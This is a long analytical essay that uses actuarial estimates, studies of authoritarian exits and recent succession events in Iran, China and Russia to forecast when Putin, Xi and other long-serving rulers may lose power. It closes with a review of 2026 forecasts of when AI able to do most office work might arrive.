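The two corrections do not simply cancel out, because Olenski and colleagues measured the effect of office on men who already had privileged lives. Their 23% increase therefore applies to a risk that good care has already reduced. The assumption here is that good care cuts the risk by a third, which is a guess.

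| Man and assumption | h | b | Dead within 5 years | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Chinese man of 73 | 3.3% | 0.095 | 19% | 42% | 67% |
| Average Russian man of 74 | 5.5% | 0.07 | 28% | 55% | 77% |
| Man of 73 with a third less risk | 2.2% | 0.095 | 13% | 31% | 52% |
| The same man with 23% added for office | 2.7% | 0.095 | 16% | 36% | 59% |

The last row is probably the most realistic for Xi, and Putin's figures should be slightly higher if he is equally healthy for his age. Even so, each is more likely than not to be alive in 2036.

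Leaders have strong reasons to conceal a serious illness, so the public cannot tell whether Xi or Putin has one. The average death rate for men their age already includes the sick, so this uncertainty does not justify a higher estimate. Suppose that one 73-year-old man in ten has an illness that gives him a 20% chance of dying within a year, and that the other nine each have a 1.4% chance. Their average risk is still about 3.3%, and outsiders who don't know which group a leader belongs to should use that average. A video of a president playing ice hockey is weak evidence that he is well, because a sick president would also have reason to release one.

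Good evidence of illness should change the estimate a lot. OSW mentions recurring signs of declining health in Lukashenko. His risk in the table is 3.0% because the formula uses only his age. If he has a serious chronic disease, that number is much too low.

Illness can also end a ruler's power before he dies. Artur da Costa e Silva, the military ruler of Brazil, suffered a cerebral thrombosis in 1969 and was removed from his duties before he died that December. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Dictator Demise Study* (2019) nevertheless records him as a natural death in office. Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria had a stroke in 2013, rarely spoke in public afterwards, and stayed on as president until 2019. In cases like his, other people gradually take over the decisions while the ruler keeps the title. A ruler's personal power is therefore likely to end somewhat before his death, and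 in a few cases years before.

### The other ways out

*After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) has the best figures on how rulers of this kind leave power. It covers 181 leaders of 123 authoritarian regimes that were in power at some point between 1992 and 2019. It excludes monarchies and counts the person who really ruled, whatever their title, so Putin counts as Russia's leader from 2008 to 2012, when Dmitry Medvedev was president.

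| Rulers with at least 20 years in power | Died in office | Revolt | Coup | Civil war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 24% | 10% | Not given |
| Personalist | 40% | 20% | Less than for all | 13% |
| Personalist and aged 65 or over | 50% | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Death in office is the most common exit in every row. The shares do not add up to 100% because some rulers resigned, lost an election or fell to a foreign army. The percentages are also less precise than they look. Only some of the 181 leaders lasted twenty years, and fewer were also personalist and over 65, so a few cases could change the percentages by several points.

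Putin, Lukashenko and several of the African presidents fit the bottom row best. Xi doesn't belong in the table yet, because he has been in power for 14 years and won't reach 20 until 2032. He also governs through a party with about a hundred million members, even if he dominates it. Kim and Mojtaba Khamenei haven't ruled for long enough either, and King Salman doesn't fit because he is a monarch.

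Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also found that rulers who were at least 65 and had governed for at least twenty years ruled for a median of 30 years in total. Those who were also highly personalist ruled for an average of 36 years.

Putin has ruled for almost 27 years, and his expected time left must be longer than the three or so years that would bring him to that median. The median covers everyone who reached twenty years, including men who lost power in their twenty-first, and Putin has already outlasted them. Lukashenko, Isaias, Museveni, Biya and Obiang have all passed 30 years.

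Changing the rules to stay in power is also a sign of strength. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found thirteen authoritarian leaders who extended their term limits between 1992 and 2009. Twelve stayed for at least another decade or died in office. The exception was Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, whom a revolt drove out after seven years. Putin reset his term limits in 2020.

#### Why insiders rarely remove an old hand

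The low share for coups looks surprising, since insiders organise most unconstitutional removals of autocrats. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz use Milan Svolik's explanation that a long tenure is a sign that a dictator is "established" and no longer "contested", and that insiders seldom bring down established dictators. Soviet history fits this pattern. Colleagues pushed out Georgy Malenkov after about two years and Nikita Khrushchev after nine, while Stalin lasted 26 years and Leonid Brezhnev 18, and both died in office of natural causes.

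Two things could produce this pattern. A ruler may become safer with time, as he replaces doubtful generals with loyal ones and the punishment of plotters deters others. Or weak rulers may fall early, so that those who remain were strong from the beginning. Suppose there are a hundred new dictators, half of whom face a 20% chance of a coup each year while the other half face 2%. The average risk at the start is 11%. Ten years later, about 5 of the weak ones and 41 of the strong ones are left, and the average risk among them is 4%, although no individual ruler's risk has fallen.

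Sudduth and Bell (2018) argue in *The Rise Predicts the Fall* that a leader who wins power by rebellion or a major coup starts out strong because he has shown his rivals how many people will fight for him. They estimate that such leaders are three to five times less likely to be forced out than those who rise in an irregular reshuffle of the ruling elite. Museveni and Isaias both came to power at the head of rebel armies. But the advantage fades as old allies drift away, so it is little help in judging how secure either man is now.

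According to Sudduth and Bell, rivals often challenge a new leader soon after he takes over because even a normal succession reveals little about how much support he has. On this reasoning, Mojtaba Khamenei may be less secure over the next few years than some rulers twenty-five years older, even though his annual risk of dying is only 0.7%.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith analysed 1,473 leaders, including democratic ones, and separated removal under the regime's normal rules, such as by a party vote, from removal by coup or revolution. For leaders who relied on very few supporters, the risk of removal under the rules fell steeply with time in office, but the risk of a coup or revolution stayed about the same. A long-established autocrat may therefore be as likely to be removed by a coup or revolution as he was earlier in his rule.

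In their estimates, being ten years older raises a ruler's risk of removal under the rules by about 10%, of a coup or revolution by about 60%, and of death in office by about 120%. For an 80-year-old who has ruled for forty years, long tenure lowers the risk of losing power and age raises it, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

#### Illness can bring a ruler down before it kills him

Age endangers a ruler because it lowers what supporters can expect from staying loyal. Suppose a general is almost certain to keep his post while the ruler lives, but has only a 20% chance of keeping it under anyone else. If the ruler has a 97% chance of surviving the year, a loyal general's chance of keeping his post is 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.2, or about 98%. If the general learns that the ruler has cancer and only a 50% chance of surviving the year, that falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%. Joining a plot then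 begins to look reasonable, especially if the plotters promise him a post.

To test this, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith classified the causes of death of 1,048 leaders who died less than ten years after leaving office, mostly from obituaries. They separated chronic diseases, which people close to the leader would probably have noticed, from sudden ones. A leader in the last year of his life with a chronic illness was nearly four times as likely to be removed by domestic opponents as a healthy leader. When the cause of death was not chronic, the risk was about two and a half times as high as a healthy leader's.

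Economic growth was higher under leaders who were close to death from chronic illness, which is evidence against the idea that sick leaders fall because they govern badly. It fits the idea that they spend more to keep their supporters loyal. The study can't show who knew about each illness at the time, and classifying a "heart attack" as chronic or sudden often took guesswork. But the finding that sick leaders are more likely to lose power makes sense, and it means that death and removal are not independent risks, since the rulers most likely to die next year are also among the most likely to be removed first.

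#### Few simply retire

The present rulers could retire, but a recent example gives them little encouragement. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan stepped down as president in 2019 after 29 years and kept real power as chairman of the Security Council. Many people thought Putin might copy him. When protests broke out in January 2022, Nazarbayev's chosen successor used them to force him out and arrest his allies.

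Deciding whether a ruler retired voluntarily requires judgement. José Eduardo dos Santos left office in Angola in 2017 after 38 years. The American Foreign Policy Council lists his departure as a voluntary retirement, while Kendall-Taylor and Frantz call it a forced resignation.

### Why death alone gives the minimum

Death removes a ruler from power, so his chance of leaving by a given date is at least as high as his chance of dying by then. The possibility of a coup, revolt, resignation or assassination can only raise his chance of leaving. At the start of 2026, Ali Khamenei was 86, and the formula would have given him about an 11% chance of dying within the year. He was killed two months later, which the formula could not have predicted.

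The risk of exits other than natural death is easiest to estimate for Putin, since he clearly matches the personalist rulers over 65, half of whom died in office and half of whom left in other ways. We can therefore assume that his risk of leaving alive or by violence is as large today as his risk of natural death, which is 3.6% a year in the table of rulers. His chance of staying in power then depends on whether the extra risk stays constant or grows with age as fast as the risk of death does.

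| Putin's chance of having left power | Within 5 years | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural death only | 21% | 45% | 70% |
| Other exits add a constant 3.6% a year | 34% | 62% | 83% |
| Other exits grow as fast as the risk of death | 37% | 70% | 91% |

The middle row is more plausible than the bottom one, because the risks of removal that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated rise more slowly with age than the risk of death. The assumption that the two risks are equal today is rougher. The fifty-fifty split describes how such rulers' careers ended, not the odds in any particular year, and Kendall-Taylor and Frantz warn that their figures are a baseline and not a prediction. They wrote just after the invasion of Ukraine and thought the war had made an early exit by Putin more likely, but he is still in power more than four years later.

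Too few leaders of large ruling parties have held this much personal power for as long as Xi to form a useful comparison group. His chance of dying within ten years is somewhere between 31% and 42%. His chance of losing power in that time is higher by an unknown amount, because he could also leave power while alive. The estimate of his chance of dying could be too high if his doctors are better than assumed here, or if medicine improves quickly in the next decade.

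## Iran, China and Russia: one succession completed and two pending

A ruler's risk of death rises smoothly with age, but his other chances to leave power cluster around dates such as party congresses and elections. The rules for replacing him decide who has the advantage when he dies. Iran went through a succession in 2026, while China and Russia have yet to do so.

### Iran replaced its leader in eight days

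US and Israeli airstrikes killed Ali Khamenei on 28 February 2026, at the start of a war. He was 86 and had held Iran's highest political and religious office, that of supreme leader, since 1989.

The Iranian constitution requires the Assembly of Experts, 88 clerics whom voters elect from a vetted list, to choose a new leader as soon as possible. Until it does, most of the leader's powers pass to a council of the president, the head of the judiciary and a cleric from the Guardian Council, which vets laws and election candidates. President Masoud Pezeshkian and the head of the judiciary, Gholamhossein Mohseni Ejei, therefore had to run the state with a senior cleric in the first week of the war.

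They did so for eight days. On 8 March the assembly elected Khamenei's second son, Mojtaba, then 56, according to RFE/RL's *Mojtaba Khamenei Follows In Father's Footsteps As Iran's New Supreme Leader*. He was the first son of a supreme leader to succeed his father.

Mojtaba Khamenei was an awkward choice to defend. The 1979 revolution had overthrown a king, and the former prime minister Mir Hossein Mousavi warned in 2022 that hereditary rule was coming back. Mojtaba had never held a government post, and his clerical rank was fairly low, although a news agency with ties to the seminaries had been calling him an ayatollah for some years. A member of the Assembly of Experts said in 2024 that the elder Khamenei opposed his son succeeding him.

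He did have connections from two decades at the centre of his father's office, where he coordinated between the clergy and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the powerful military force that protects the regime. Observers believe the Guards backed him. He had much of an heir's influence, but his father had never named him successor, so nobody could openly rally to him as one. This avoided part of the crown-prince problem.

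No faction appears to have contested the choice by force, so this was a succession without a succession crisis.

### A ruler nobody has seen

Mojtaba Khamenei was badly wounded in the strike that killed his father and his wife. He neither attended his father's main funeral ceremonies in July nor sent a written message, Hafezi and McDowall reported in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (2026). AFP reporters ask in South China Morning Post's *Mojtaba Khamenei’s absence signals shifting role for Iran leader* (2026) whether he was too badly injured to attend or feared that Israel or the United States would target him too, and both could be true.

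By 28 August, Iranians had not seen their supreme leader or heard his voice. *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) described a vacuum at the heart of the leadership while the country faced critical decisions about the war.

In early December, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told a forum in Doha that Khamenei was still staying out of sight for security reasons but received regular reports, gave instructions and had full control. Television presenters continued to read out his messages, according to Kommersant's *Власти Ирана объяснили, почему Хаменеи не появляется на публике* (2026). Araghchi also admitted that he had never met the new leader or spoken to him by telephone, as NEWSru.co.il reported in *Глава МИД Ирана заявил, что до сих пор не встретился с Моджтабой Хаменеи* (2026).

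The foreign minister's admission that he and his leader have not spoken in nine months, a period that included a war and negotiations with the United States, is better evidence than his assurance that the leader is in control. Any foreign minister would give that assurance, whether or not it was true, but he gains nothing by revealing that they have not spoken.

Those negotiations give some idea of who makes Iran's decisions. In July, Araghchi said that a six-member committee had led the nuclear talks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran FM reveals security committee led nuclear talks*. Pezeshkian played a central part, as did Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, the speaker of parliament and a former Guards commander. According to DW's *Iran after Khamenei* (2026), state media circulated a statement in Khamenei's name saying that he had "in principle" held a different position but agreed to talks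 after Pezeshkian promised to protect the rights of the Iranian people and the interests of Iran's allies. If the statement is genuine, the president persuaded the supreme leader to give way on one of the biggest decisions of the year.

The Guards have played a decisive role in the confrontation with Washington. The researcher Mojtaba Najafi told DW that a power struggle within the Guards was likely and that Iran's direction would depend on it.

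Most plausibly, a small group of officials and commanders makes most decisions and Khamenei approves them, sometimes after an argument. Outsiders can't rule out that he is more active than this, or too ill even to approve decisions. If the group is in charge, Iran currently has no single autocrat, and a 57-year-old's low risk of death is a poor guide to how long the arrangement will last.

The elder Khamenei may be the reason the Iranian state can work without a visible leader. The political analyst Reza Talebi told DW that Khamenei had steadily moved influence away from senior clerics and towards the security institutions and his own office. These organisations had their own commanders, money and routines, and carried on after he was gone.

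### What carries over from Iran

Khamenei was removed from power by force, which cannot be forecast from a life table. Xi and Putin are less exposed to that danger because both command large nuclear arsenals, and any state that tried to kill them would risk nuclear war.

The strike that killed the ruler also nearly killed his successor, which shows a drawback of keeping an heir close. If the successor had died too, the assembly would have had to choose among men with weaker ties to the Guards, and the succession might have gone much less smoothly.

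Iran's regime found a human successor in eight days while under bombardment, and did not need AI to do it. This supports the view that elites can usually agree on a replacement, though the war may have made agreement easier. Clerics who disliked hereditary rule could hardly contest it during an air campaign, and they might have had more room to object if the previous leader had died naturally in peacetime.

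Events in Iran since March offer some evidence on whether an elite would ever obey a dead ruler's AI. Iran's foreign minister serves a leader he has never spoken to, and the public knows that leader only from texts that other people read aloud. This somewhat resembles a council of guardians applying the answers of a model that imitates the late ruler. Officials can apparently coordinate around messages they cannot verify, at least for nine months and when the alternative is an open struggle. But they presumably believe that a living man is behind the messages and might one day appear in person and dismiss them. They would not have the same reason to fear a model unless somebody who controlled the police was willing to act on its output.

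### How China chooses its leader

In China the Communist Party picks the ruler on a five-year cycle. In practice, the top leaders settle the important names before the party's national congress, and the delegates approve them. Formally, about 2,300 delegates meet in Beijing and elect a Central Committee of about 200 full members. The day after the congress closes, the new committee elects the Politburo (24 people in 2022), its Standing Committee (7) and the general secretary, who must be a member of the Standing Committee.

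Xi is general secretary of the party, president of the state, and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The presidency is the weakest of the three posts, and the national legislature fills it in the March after each party congress.

On 11 March 2018 China's legislature voted by 2,958 to 2 to delete the clause that limited a president to two consecutive terms. No such limit had ever applied to Xi's party or military posts, so he could have given up the presidency in 2023 and kept nearly all his power. By removing the limit, he signalled that he did not intend to follow the custom of leaving after ten years.

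That custom also included showing the party its next leader well in advance. Hu Jintao joined the Standing Committee in 1992 and took over in 2002, and Xi joined in 2007 and took over in 2012. Each heir therefore had at least five years to learn the job and make allies while officials got used to him. No obvious successor joined the Standing Committee in 2017 or 2022.

A leader can give up a post without giving up power. Yang (2026), a US-based Chinese dissident, points out in *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum* that Jiang Zemin gave up the party leadership in 2002 but kept command of the military for two more years, which weakened his successor, Hu Jintao. Xi could do the same, in which case the date he formally stepped down as general secretary would be too early to count as the date he lost power.

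If Xi died tomorrow, the vice-president would automatically become president, but the party has no equivalent rule for its general secretary. Its charter provides for no deputy, so the Central Committee would have to meet and elect a new leader, presumably after the surviving members of the Standing Committee had agreed on one. This works well if they agree quickly, but if they don't, no official has a clear right to give orders in the meantime.

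### Fewer men around Xi

The party's next congress, its 21st, is due in autumn 2027, when Xi will be 74. He will be 79 at the following one, in 2032.

The Central Committee holds a full session, or plenum, at least once a year, and these meetings can reveal an heir between party congresses. A plenum in October 2010 made Xi vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, two years before he became party leader. Xi still had no designated successor after the plenum of October 2026, about a year before the next congress.

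Meanwhile the Politburo has been shrinking. On 24 November 2026 the authorities announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai. *Another Politburo member goes down* (Bishop, 2026) lists him as the fourth member of the current Politburo to fall, after He Weidong, Ma Xingrui and Zhang Youxia. That is four of the 23 members other than Xi, or about one in six.

Zhang and He mattered most for a succession. As vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, the two generals were the country's most senior officers. In a sudden succession, civilian leaders would have needed such men to assure them of the army's support. By removing them, Xi eliminated two possible threats to himself, but also lost commanders who could have kept the troops in their barracks while the party argued. Their replacements, who owe their careers to Xi, will have no such obligation to his successor.

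### Why Chen Jining fell

The official notice is very short. Two disciplinary bodies are investigating Chen for "suspected severe violations of discipline and laws", according to Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026). Such phrases usually mean corruption, but they can cover almost anything, including disloyalty.

Chen, 62, is an environmental engineer with a doctorate from Imperial College London. He ran Tsinghua University, the environment ministry and then the city of Beijing before moving to Shanghai in 2022. He owed much of this rise to Xi. Most Shanghai party chiefs since 1989 have gone on to the Standing Committee, including Jiang, Xi and the current premier, Li Qiang. Observers saw Chen as a candidate for the committee in 2027, as The Straits Times reported in *Shanghai party pledges loyalty to Beijing as top official faces investigation* (2026).

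This may be a corruption case. Shanghai is rich, its party secretary has a say in a great deal of land and money, and Xi's anti-corruption campaign has reached very high officials before. The timing could also be routine. The party vets candidates for promotion in the year before a congress, so investigators are most likely to look closely at somebody like Chen then.

Yang prefers the other reading, that Chen fell because he looked like an heir. Yang concedes that Chen may well have been corrupt, but thinks many officials with this much power are, and so asks why investigators targeted Chen when they did. The Yale political scientist Daniel Mattingly had called Chen a potential successor who might take over in 2032. Singapore's former prime minister had met him and spoken of getting to know China's next generation of leaders. On this reading, such attention gave Xi a crown-prince problem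 whether or not Chen wanted the job.

Yang could have cited the precedent of Sun Zhengcai, the party secretary of Chongqing, who at 53 was one of the two men observers most often named as Xi's successor. The party removed him in July 2017, three months before that year's congress, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison for bribery.

But the case of Hu Chunhua, the other man on that shortlist, counts against the theory. Hu was never put on trial. Xi kept him off the Standing Committee in 2017, and he lost his Politburo seat in 2022. If Xi had only wanted to stop Chen from becoming his heir, he could have passed Chen over just as quietly in 2027 and avoided the embarrassment of an investigation into his own protégé.

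Chen was also too old to look like more than a stopgap heir. He would have been 68 in the autumn of 2032, while Hu Jintao and Xi were both 59 when they took over.

A coincidence is more likely than it sounds. Suppose observers regard five of the 23 other Politburo members as possible heirs, and investigators pick four of the 23 at random. The chance that they pick at least one possible heir is 1 − (18 × 17 × 16 × 15)/(23 × 22 × 21 × 20), or about 65%. The number five is invented, but with so many supposed heirs, the fall of one is weak evidence that Xi is targeting them. None of the three who fell before Chen was a likely next leader. Two were generals aged about 70 or more, and the third was a former party secretary of Xinjiang in his late sixties.

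The heir theory is therefore possible but weaker than Yang suggests. Bishop, who writes a widely read newsletter on Chinese politics, admits to having no idea what got Chen into trouble. In the weeks before the announcement, the main rumour was about another Politburo member, Yuan Jiajun of Chongqing, which suggests how little outsiders can see.

Xi's motive may not matter much for the succession. There is now one fewer plausible successor, and every ambitious official in his fifties has seen what can happen to someone foreigners call a potential successor. The sensible response for these officials is to be useful without standing out, which makes it harder for the party to agree on anyone later.

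Chen Jining is the first serving Shanghai party chief to face investigation since Chen Liangyu in 2006, according to CNA's *China investigates Shanghai party chief Chen Jining, Xinhua says* (2026). The post is worth watching because Xi Jinping took it a few months after Chen Liangyu's fall and was on the Standing Committee by the end of 2007.

### Who takes over if Putin dies

Russia has a clearer succession rule than China. If the president dies, resigns or becomes permanently unable to do the job, the prime minister becomes acting president at once, and the country must elect a new president within three months. An acting president controls the armed forces and the security services but can't dissolve the lower house of parliament, call a referendum or propose changes to the constitution.

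Putin came to power through this rule. Boris Yeltsin resigned on 31 December 1999, about six months before the end of his term, and Putin, who had been prime minister for less than five months, became acting president. He won the election on 26 March 2000, 86 days later. The short deadline helped him a lot, because his rivals had been preparing for a vote in June, while he was already in office, had the television coverage and was leading a popular war.

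The rule is much less clear about illness, because the constitution doesn't set out who decides that a president is permanently unable to govern, or on what medical evidence. Yeltsin handed his powers to his prime minister for about a day in November 1996 while surgeons operated on his heart, but he did so voluntarily and took them back himself. If Putin had a severe stroke and his doctors disagreed about whether he would recover, the people around him could argue for weeks over whether the three months had begun.

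Russia's prime minister is Mikhail Mishustin, a 60-year-old former head of the tax service. The law makes him a kind of heir whether Putin likes it or not. Putin can't leave the post empty for long, but he can keep its holder weak. The political scientist Petrov (2026) writes in *There's a New Generation Rising in the Kremlin* that a recent government reshuffle sharply reduced Mishustin's power. Most commentators explain the reshuffle as a way to free up money for the war in Ukraine. Petrov accepts this but also sees the reshuffle as part of a generational change that Putin is managing himself.

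Putin's current term ends in May 2030, when he will be 77. Because his term limits were reset, he can run once more and stay until May 2036, when he will be 83. He has put someone else forward for the presidency only once, in 2008, when he chose Dmitry Medvedev and became prime minister himself.

In February 2026, OSW found no sign that Putin means to choose a successor or leave voluntarily. OSW's *The Kremlin's Loyal Praetorians* (2026) argues that a transfer of power would be too risky for him, because the elite would start competing and could destabilise a system that the war has already weakened.

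They also list three reasons the elite obeys Putin: its members fear for their property and their lives if he suspects them, they make money from the war, and they see no alternative to him. The last reason will disappear when he dies, and whether they remain afraid will depend on who controls the security services. They could also fight each other over the profits from the war.

### Thirteen deputies instead of an heir

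Putin may be trying to avoid the problem by having no heir. According to a study by the New Eurasian Strategies Centre, a research group, he is preparing a circle of 13 trusted people and dividing the work of government among them. The study calls them *namestniki*, an old Russian word for the men who governed provinces in the ruler's name. *Наместники Путина* (2026), from RFE/RL's Russian service, Radio Svoboda, covered the study just before Putin turned 74 in October.

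The centre had published it earlier, on its own website, as *Generational Change and the Redistribution of Power within the Regime*. It was out by 26 September, when Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tredici «viceré» per lo zar* (2026) attributed it to Petrov and described a team for a transition that leaves Putin in power. The vicegerents are supposed to help him govern in old age, but this does not mean he plans to hand over to them.

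Petrov argues that Putin has relied on people he has known for decades, most of them within five years of his own age, and that they are becoming less effective as they age. The system has no regular way to replace them, so since 2024 Putin has been replacing them himself. He began preparing in 2016 and 2017, when he sent several former adjutants and federal officials to govern regions. He later brought the successful ones back to Moscow. The younger appointees are now gaining influence while the older officials slowly lose their functions.

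Some of the names on the list also circulate as possible successors. Radio Svoboda names five of the thirteen. The journalist Mary Ilyushina picked seven likely contenders in a Washington Post column, which Focus published in Ukrainian as *Мішустін, Патрушев, Кирієнко, Собянін* (2026).

| Name | Age | Background | Who names him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikhail Mishustin | 60 | Prime minister, former tax chief | Both |
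| Sergei Sobyanin | 68 | Mayor of Moscow | Both |
| Dmitry Patrushev | 49 | Former agriculture minister, son of a former security chief | Both |
| Andrei Belousov | 67 | Economist who became defence minister | Radio Svoboda |
| Dmitry Medvedev | 61 | President from 2008 to 2012 | Radio Svoboda |
| Alexei Dyumin | 54 | Former bodyguard of Putin and regional governor | Ilyushina |
| Sergei Kiriyenko | 64 | Has long managed domestic politics for the Kremlin | Ilyushina |
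| Denis Manturov | 57 | Former industry minister | Ilyushina |
| Boris Kovalchuk | 49 | Former energy executive, son of a banker close to Putin | Ilyushina |

Some of the last four may be among the eight vicegerents whom Radio Svoboda leaves out.

Age differences among the possible successors are part of the problem. An essay in Foreign Affairs, which Vecer summarised in *ПО ПУТИН* (2026), argues that Putin has blocked the normal succession of generations for so long that much younger people, including relatives of his inner circle, may overtake officials in their fifties and sixties who consider themselves his natural heirs. Patrushev and Kovalchuk are two such relatives. A 64-year-old who has waited twenty years for the top job has little reason to accept a 49-year-old with a famous father, because he knows he won't get another chance.

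While Putin is alive, a circle of thirteen is safer for him than a single heir, because no member is strong enough to challenge him alone and each can watch the others. But after his death, there is no obvious person to rally around. If each of the thirteen has a 90% chance of sticking to whatever they have agreed, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them do so is 0.9^13, or about 25%. In reality their decisions would depend heavily on each other, and a few could defect without doing much harm. But an agreement among thirteen people has many more ways to fail than an agreement among three, especially when a presidential election is due within three months and only one of them can win it.

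Mishustin would start that contest with a legal advantage, as Putin did in 2000, and the others would have to decide very quickly whether to back him. If they have all spent years keeping him weak, they might accept him because he would frighten them less than a stronger candidate.

### Rumours about Putin's health

Since 2022, tabloids and anonymous Telegram channels have claimed that Putin had cancer, Parkinson's disease and, in October 2023, a fatal heart attack. The Kremlin denies that he is ill, but it would do so even if he were. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in July 2022 that as far as the agency could tell, Putin was "entirely too healthy".

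None of this is a diagnosis, and rumours about Putin's health have a poor record. If the 2022 stories of terminal cancer had been true, he would probably be dead by now. A long absence that his office couldn't explain, or a sudden and orderly transfer of powers to the prime minister, would be much better evidence of serious illness.

### Political dates and medical ones

| Date | Ruler and age | Occasion | What could happen |
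|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2027 | Xi, 74 | 21st Party Congress | Probably a fourth term; an heir may join the Standing Committee |
| March 2028 | Xi, 74 | Legislature elects the president | He could give up this post and keep the other two |
| Spring 2030 | Putin, 77 | Presidential election and end of term | He runs again, or puts forward somebody else as in 2008 |
| Autumn 2032 | Xi, 79 | 22nd Party Congress | A handover, or a fifth term |
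| May 2036 | Putin, 83 | Legal limit on his presidency | He leaves office or changes the constitution again |

At these political junctures, a ruler has to act to stay in power, and a planned exit is easiest. Only the last involves a legal bar, which Putin has already postponed once. Xi faces no legal limit, so he will leave at a congress only if he chooses to or if his colleagues are strong enough to insist.

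If Xi takes a fourth term in 2027, no scheduled event will require him to leave during the following five years, so his exit in that period will depend on his health unless someone removes him by force or forces him to resign. Putin is already in the same position until spring 2030, and he has roughly a one-in-seven chance of dying before then. If he wins again, the same will be true until 2036.

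Health can also affect what happens at scheduled congresses and elections. A ruler who knows that he is seriously ill may use the next one to install a successor while he is still able to protect him. A Russian president wouldn't have to wait for an election. Yeltsin resigned early, and Putin could do the same at any time after appointing a prime minister he trusted. Such an exit would look political from outside, even though illness had caused it.

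China's party congress in 2027 will provide the first real evidence. Hu and Xi both took over at 59. A successor who took over at that age in 2032 would be 54 at the 2027 congress, and would need to join the Standing Committee then to have the five years of preparation that Xi had. If the seven or so members named that autumn are all in their sixties and seventies, a handover in 2032 will look unlikely, and the date of Xi's departure will probably depend on his health.

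## When AI able to carry on a government might arrive, and who would have it

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do most office work now range from 2027 to the second half of the century. They differ partly because forecasters are predicting different things and made their forecasts at different times. In November 2026, new evidence persuaded several of them that such AI is much closer than they had thought.

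### The case for 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's latest forecast for two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists when an AI company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. The second is TED-AI (Top-Expert-Dominating AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. All the forecasters think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

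Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The group is urging companies to do that, so the actual chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 is somewhat lower than these figures.

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, still saw only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Anthropic is one of the leading AI companies.

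A small METR team spent 11 weeks on the study, examining performance data for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. The team tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

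Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. One way to get this figure is to treat the doubling as a product of several factors, with AI contributing 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%.

Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training, but researchers control only the methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that they would have to improve three times as fast if they normally supply half of all progress, or two and a half times as fast if they normally supply two-thirds.

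Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so speeding up their work brings diminishing returns. In Cotra's simple model, the speed-up in researchers' work must be the square of the speed-up in methods, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast for methods to improve two to three times as fast. Cotra thinks researchers today may need to work about ten times as fast, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Better AI would speed researchers up further, and they would then build still better AI.

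Lifland and colleagues extrapolated in several ways to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher might arrive. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up point to mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated point to late 2027. Among the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027.

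The dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most of these methods extrapolate from about a year of data, much of it from one company.

### Reasons to expect it later

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR listed the material it had seen but could not discuss, and acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

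On the public evidence, the acceleration could be anywhere from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, as Lorica notes. Adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4-fold. AI's share would then be 1.4^0.8, or about 1.3, much less alarming than 1.7.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed the finding but then had doubts, one of them about the computing power that researchers use for experiments rather than training. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers suddenly became more productive would have strong reason to give them more of it. According to a model that Tadepalli borrows from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, if experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would speed up progress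 by about 24%.

Tadepalli also doubts the staff reports. By October, Anthropic employees were reporting in informal Slack polls that AI made them 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even if the speed-up were only sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to keep the latest models. This implies that AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast.

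That comparison is a bit unfair, since OpenAI's researchers were choosing between the latest models and an older one, GPT-5.2, which was already useful. The gain over having no AI must be larger. But a twelvefold speed-up still looks too high, as people tend to remember the times when AI saved them the most work.

Tadepalli's other objection matters more for autocrats. Even if AI soon takes over AI research, it may not quickly become good at everything else, because developers might lack data on other kinds of work, or a reliable way to tell good work from bad. METR's evidence covers AI research but does not cover this later step. A dictator who wants his policies to outlive him needs an AI that understands ministries, provinces and generals, so an AI that is superhuman only at AI research would be little direct help to him.

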